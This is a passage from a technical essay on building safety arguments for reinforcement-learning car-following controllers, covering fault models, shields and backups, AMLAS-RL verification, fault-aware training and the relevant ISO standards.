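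Khlaaf's objection is strongest against using a failure rate instead of looking for design mistakes. It is weaker against measuring moderate rates, since 300,000 representative hours without a failure are good evidence for a rate below one in 100,000 hours, though only under the test conditions. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, but Texas Instruments can state rates for its hardware under the neutron radiation at sea level in New York, and engineers can adjust them for a car in the mountains. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody knew how to describe the "stress" of a program's surroundings well enough to make a similar adjustment. Learning how often a network will receive each kind of input is much the same problem.

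## What a complete safety argument would contain

A failure rate is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, which must also cover which failures matter, how the car responds to them, and the reasons to believe those responses work.

For the car-following controller, the main claim might be that the car rarely causes a collision on a motorway, whether or not one of its parts has failed. If the controller consists of the learned policy, a shield that monitors the gap, and a backup that runs on separate hardware and can brake at 3 m/s², the argument needs nine steps. Engineers have good methods for only some of them.

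| Step | State of the methods |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the hazards | Established, but split between two analyses |
| 2. Set requirements on decisions | Established for simple rules such as following distance |
| 3. Set requirements on fault handling | Established |
| 4. Write a fault model for each layer | Established for hardware, weaker for the software that runs the network |
| 5. Gather evidence for the policy | Not established for very low failure rates |
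| 6. Gather evidence for the monitor and fallback | Established if both are small |
| 7. Show that they survive the faults they answer | Partly established, because shared causes are hard to rule out |
| 8. Repeat the checks after each update | Not established for retrained weights |
| 9. Monitor the cars in service | Partly established, because silent errors leave little trace |

### Hazards and requirements

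The car could get too close to the car ahead, brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind, or stop in a traffic lane. A fault or an unsafe decision could cause any of these, so engineers have to look for both. Car makers usually do this in separate analyses, one under ISO 26262 and one under ISO 21448.

A hazard can look unimportant in a fault analysis and serious in an ISO 21448 analysis. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chip company Qualcomm. The hazard is that a hands-off driving system, which lets the driver release the steering wheel on suitable roads, switches on where the road is unsuitable. The fault analysis gave this hazard no integrity level, because the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis rated the possible injuries as severe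 and called for a further assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that this risk was too high so they could continue the example, so the example does not show how often a fault analysis misses such hazards.

The requirements on decisions could include keeping the gap that the following-distance formula gives, and braking hard only when the gap calls for it. The requirements on fault handling need to be just as specific:

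- If the main computer stops or sends wrong commands, the backup must start to slow the car within 0.43 seconds, the time available in the earlier example with a braking leader.
- No single fault may disable both the main computer and the backup.
- The car must test the backup at every start, so that a broken backup cannot go unnoticed for months.
- After a fault, the car must leave the traffic lane if it can still steer and move.

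### A fault model for each layer

A fault model is a simplified list of what can go wrong in each part. It does not need to include every physical cause, because many causes have the same effect. For example, a particle strike and a voltage dip can both flip a bit.

TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, recommends applying such a model to every element of the system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. For the car's seven layers, the model might look like this:

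| Layer | Fault to assume | What the backup needs to survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A reading sticks, drifts or jumps | Its own distance and speed sensors |
| Memory | A bit flips or sticks | Its own memory |
| Processor or accelerator | A result is wrong or missing | Its own processor |
| Operating system | Programs hang or run late | No shared operating system |
| Inference software | An input has the wrong scale | Separately written input code |
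| In-vehicle network | A message arrives late, altered or never | A second route to the brakes |
| Actuators | The brakes deliver too little force | A second brake circuit, or a gap that allows for weak brakes |

Engineers can take a list of hardware faults from existing standards. Faults in the inference software are harder to list because they are design mistakes, and nobody can anticipate every mistake a programmer might make.

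Each item in the third column also costs money. A backup with its own radar, processor and route to the brakes is much more expensive than a second program on the main computer. A designer who leaves out an item has to explain why the corresponding fault is rare enough or harmless enough to accept.

According to TR 5469, deep neural networks have low vulnerability to transient bit flips. The fault-injection experiments support this for most single flips, but the Minecraft planner failed when only about 2 bits in 100 million were wrong, so engineers need to test the network they intend to use. TR 5469 suggests injecting faults into individual weights, which can also reveal the few parts of a network that need protection.

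### Evidence for the policy

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on gathering evidence for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its method, AMLAS-RL, adapts AMLAS, an older method for networks that learn from labelled examples. A reinforcement learning policy has no fixed set of examples, so AMLAS-RL uses a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they can't tune the policy to pass it.

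Developers work through six stages: defining the system's safety requirements, translating them for the policy, planning the training and tests, training, verification and deployment. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. Each stage produces part of the written argument.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

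| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 steps | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests, which were random, but missed two of its three requirements in deliberately difficult tests that started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the planning stage. The random tests had not revealed this weakness because their results were averaged.

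The results are less conclusive than a pass or fail suggests. With 1,000 missions, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, and the drop to 57.6% could also be chance. The test of the second requirement is weak because an average of 15.94 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20. Some missions could have taken much longer.

The verification team also used data from 5,000 missions to build a small probabilistic model of the vehicle, and calculated a success rate of 60.4%. The printed formulas for this check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake is probably only in the write-up. If the model checker had contained the same mistake, a vehicle that crashed in 60% of its missions would have passed.

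The requirements in this example are also far looser than those for a car. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), states that formal proofs of safety cannot yet be expected for complex AI systems. The evidence that a car's policy is safe will therefore consist mostly of tests, and tests alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

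### Evidence for the monitor and the fallback

The monitor and fallback need stronger evidence than the policy, but they are easier to check. The following-distance rule is one formula, and the fallback only has to steer and brake. Engineers can prove the rule correct and test the program that implements it on a fine grid of speeds and gaps. They also have to show that the monitor switches to the fallback early enough.

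The monitor should not be too strict either. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on a network's output can make the whole system behave like the limiter, which defeats the purpose of training a network. For instance, a shield that always enforced a gap of 98 metres would override most of what the traffic-smoothing policy had learned.

Next, engineers have to show that the monitor and fallback still work during the faults they are meant to handle. The most direct test is to inject every fault in the fault model into a complete car and measure whether the fallback brakes in time. If the fallback passes with healthy sensors but fails when the main radar's output freezes, it probably relies on that radar's reading, even though the design drawings show separate inputs.

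Testing cannot find every shared cause of failure. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but simulation can only put an upper bound on how often they occur. If 3,000 simulated emergencies produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. Engineers also need to trace power supplies, clocks, cables and code libraries by hand.

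### Updates and monitoring in service

Retraining changes the weights, and Ullrich and colleagues argue that even fine-tuning makes earlier proofs and validations of a network obsolete. Evidence about the rest of the car can remain valid. If developers retrain only the policy, the shield's proof still holds, but they must repeat the driving tests and fault injections. If the update also changes how the sensor software scales the gap, they must recheck the shield as well.

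Developers have a strong practical reason to keep the policy and the shield separate. Nobody has an accepted way to decide how much of a network's old test evidence still applies after a small change to its weights, so without this separation, a developer who updates the policy every month could spend most of each month gathering the same evidence again.

Monitoring in service checks the assumptions behind the safety argument. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year, and the expected rate of bit flips in the memory holding each car's policy is 40,000 FIT. The fleet should report about 16 corrected flips a year. If it reports 160, the assumed rate was ten times too low, and engineers can recalculate the risk before anybody is hurt. A rise in shield interventions would suggest that the traffic differs from the policy's training data.

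Silent errors are harder to count because nothing reports them. An operator could record a sample of the policy's inputs and commands, then run the same inputs through the trained weights on a healthy computer. If the commands differed by more than rounding error, that would reveal an execution fault. This check is similar to the recurrence test described earlier and, like that test, misses faults that corrupt the input before it is recorded.

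### Adding faults to the learning problem

All of these steps treat the policy as finished before anybody considers faults. Developers could instead include faults in the problem that the policy learns to solve. They add a fault condition $m$ to the state $s$, for example "healthy brakes" or "weak brakes", and let it change over time:

$$P(s', m' \mid s, m, a) = F(m' \mid m)\; T(s' \mid s, a, m)$$

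$F$ gives the probability of each next fault condition. $T$ is the usual transition probability, but it also depends on the fault condition, since weak brakes slow the car less.

The policy cannot observe $m$ directly. It receives a diagnosis $z$, which may be wrong, and keeps a belief $b(m)$, the probability of each fault condition given the diagnoses so far. In a simple version, the belief changes with each diagnosis as follows:

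$$b'(m') \propto D(z \mid m') \sum_m F(m' \mid m)\, b(m)$$

$D$ is the probability of getting that diagnosis in each fault condition.

Suppose the brakes weaken once in 10,000 hours on average, and the car last braked normally an hour ago. The chance that they are weak is about 0.01%. Whenever the car brakes, a check compares the car's deceleration with the commanded deceleration. It raises an alarm 95% of the time when the brakes are weak and 0.1% of the time when they are healthy. After one alarm, the chance of weak brakes is only about 9%, because healthy brakes are so much more common. A second alarm raises it to about 99% if the two checks' errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because a wet road could cause both alarms.

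A policy that uses this belief can respond in stages. After the first alarm, it could drop back and test the brakes gently to get a second diagnosis, a test that an ordinary policy never learns to make. After the second alarm, it could leave the motorway.

The safety requirement then has to cover the traffic and the fault together:

$$\Pr\big((s_t, m_t) \in U \text{ for some } t \le N\big) \le \delta$$

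Here $U$ is the set of unsafe combinations, $N$ is the length of the trip in steps, and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the leader can brake at 3 m/s², and the following car takes half a second to react. If the following car's brakes are healthy and as strong as the leader's, a gap of 15 metres is just enough. If a fault limits them to 2.25 m/s², the car needs 65 metres. A gap of 40 metres is therefore safe with healthy brakes but unsafe with this fault.

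Designers need to limit both the total risk and the risk given that a fault has occurred, because faults are too rare to affect the total much. If one trip in 10,000 includes a fault, a policy that crashes after every fault adds only 0.01 percentage points to the risk per trip. It could meet a total limit of 0.1% without having learned anything about faults. Training also has to include more faults than real driving would, or the policy will get little practice at handling them. TR 5469 similarly recommends that test data include dangerous but rare events in proportion to their risk.

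As explained earlier, faults in the policy's own computer are harder to build into training. One way around this is to assume the worst. The designer lets the main computer send any command at all for $\tau$ seconds, the time the backup needs to take over, and requires:

$$\text{Reach}_\tau(s) \subseteq B$$

$\text{Reach}_\tau(s)$ contains every state the car could enter during that time, and $B$ contains the states from which the backup can still avoid hitting the leader. In the earlier example, the worst command is full acceleration and the backup takes over after 0.305 seconds. A gap of 48 metres passes with 5.7 metres to spare, while a gap of 42 metres fails. The designer does not have to model the 393,216 possible bit flips in the traffic-smoothing controller, provided the same fault cannot also disable the backup.

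Researchers have built several parts of this model. HealthNet, from Zhang and colleagues, gives a robot's policy a diagnosis but sets no separate limit on danger. BERRY trains for bit errors but provides neither a diagnosis nor a limit. TR 5469 mentions such "fault-aware training" as a way to make networks more resilient, though only to the kinds of fault included in training.

Some shields and monitors, such as those from Zhou and colleagues and from Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, also allow for faults in the vehicle. The robust shield from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accepts a range of transition probabilities, and a designer could include weak brakes in that range, but the shield still relies on a correct reading of the state. None of these studies provides a safety limit that covers a changing fault, an unreliable diagnosis and a faulty computer together.

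### What current guidance asks for

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some forbid it. It addresses both unsafe decisions and faults. It describes backups, monitors, redundancy, fault injection and monitoring in service, but as a technical report it offers options rather than requirements. It gives much less space to random hardware faults in networks than to training data and testing.

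A successor, the TS 22440 series, is under development. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will contain requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance, which a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

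For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. Its own safety analysis concentrates on insufficiencies, and it relies on the older standards for hazard analysis. Because AI changes too quickly for detailed universal requirements, it calls for developers to build an argument for their own project. It also covers retraining and new approval after a car is on the road.

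| Guidance | Decisions | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes | Yes, but only briefly for random faults in networks |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in development) | Yes | Yes, together with existing standards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes, mainly through ISO 26262 |
| AMLAS-RL, from Imrie and colleagues | Yes | No fault model for the hardware |

A developer of the car-following controller could apply AMLAS-RL to the policy and ISO 26262 to the hardware, and use ISO/PAS 8800 to connect them. The developer would still have to work out how the trained policy responds to each fault.

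### A worked example with a car battery

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. Other systems rely on this estimate, although the network controls nothing itself. If the estimate is too low, the charger may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, catch fire.

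One safety argument divides the system at a "safety cage", a simple monitor around the neural network. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network, and ISO 26262 covers the monitor and other conventional parts. The monitor reads voltage and temperature, and can block an estimate that might lead to overheating.

Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network responds to stuck bits. The network receives voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers between 0 and 1. For each test, they held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge and compared the estimates with those from correct data.

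Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. High bits stuck at 0 caused large errors, while most of the same bits stuck at 1 had no effect because they were already 1. In the grid-world network described earlier, bits stuck at 1 were worse, so neither result is a general rule.

One voltage bit stuck at 1 had a strong effect only after the charge fell below about 44%, when the bit's correct value changed to 0. A test with a nearly full battery would have missed this effect. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature input more than the voltage or current input, but the temperature faults changed the estimate least. Engineers therefore cannot predict the harm from the corrupted input alone.

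If the bit that matters below 44% charge sticks at 1, it turns an input of 0.4 into 1.6, which a range check would catch. The check would miss the same bit stuck at 0, because it turns 0.9 into 0.225, which is still in range.

The experiment supports using a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor to future work. This matters because the monitor and the controller both read voltage, so a faulty voltage sensor could give both wrong readings.

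### Whether a combined argument is worth the cost

One could object that a combined argument is too large to finish. For example, testing 40 faults at 10 different moments in each of 50 traffic situations would take 20,000 tests, and testing every pair of faults would take another 390,000. All of these tests would have to be repeated for each new version of the policy. A company might reasonably prefer to make two separate arguments that it can complete.

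A simple trusted backup can reduce this work considerably. If it can recover from anything the main computer does, engineers do not need to know how the policy responds to each fault. Skoglund and colleagues say the main advantage of a safety cage is that the strictest requirements apply to parts simple enough to meet them.

A backup could greatly reduce the testing needed. If the limit is one collision with the leader per 100 million hours, testing the policy alone would take about 300 million hours without such a collision. If the backup fails in at most one emergency out of 10,000, the policy and its computer can cause one emergency per 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. About 30,000 hours of driving without an emergency could support the emergency rate, and 30,000 successful recoveries could support the backup's failure rate. However, if one emergency in 100 has a cause that also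 disables the backup, collisions would be about 100 times as frequent as the limit allows. The money saved on testing the policy is therefore best spent on separating the backup from it.

The reply works only for hazards that the monitor can recognise. Skoglund and colleagues point out that if the monitor cannot intervene in every kind of failure, safety still depends partly on the network. The car-following shield has this limitation. It can keep the car from getting too close to the leader, but it always allows braking, so it would not stop the policy from braking hard on an empty road with a truck close behind. A second monitor could block unnecessary braking, but it would have to determine that the road ahead is empty, which requires perception that is much harder to verify than a following-distance formula. If it was wrong, it could block the braking needed to prevent a crash.
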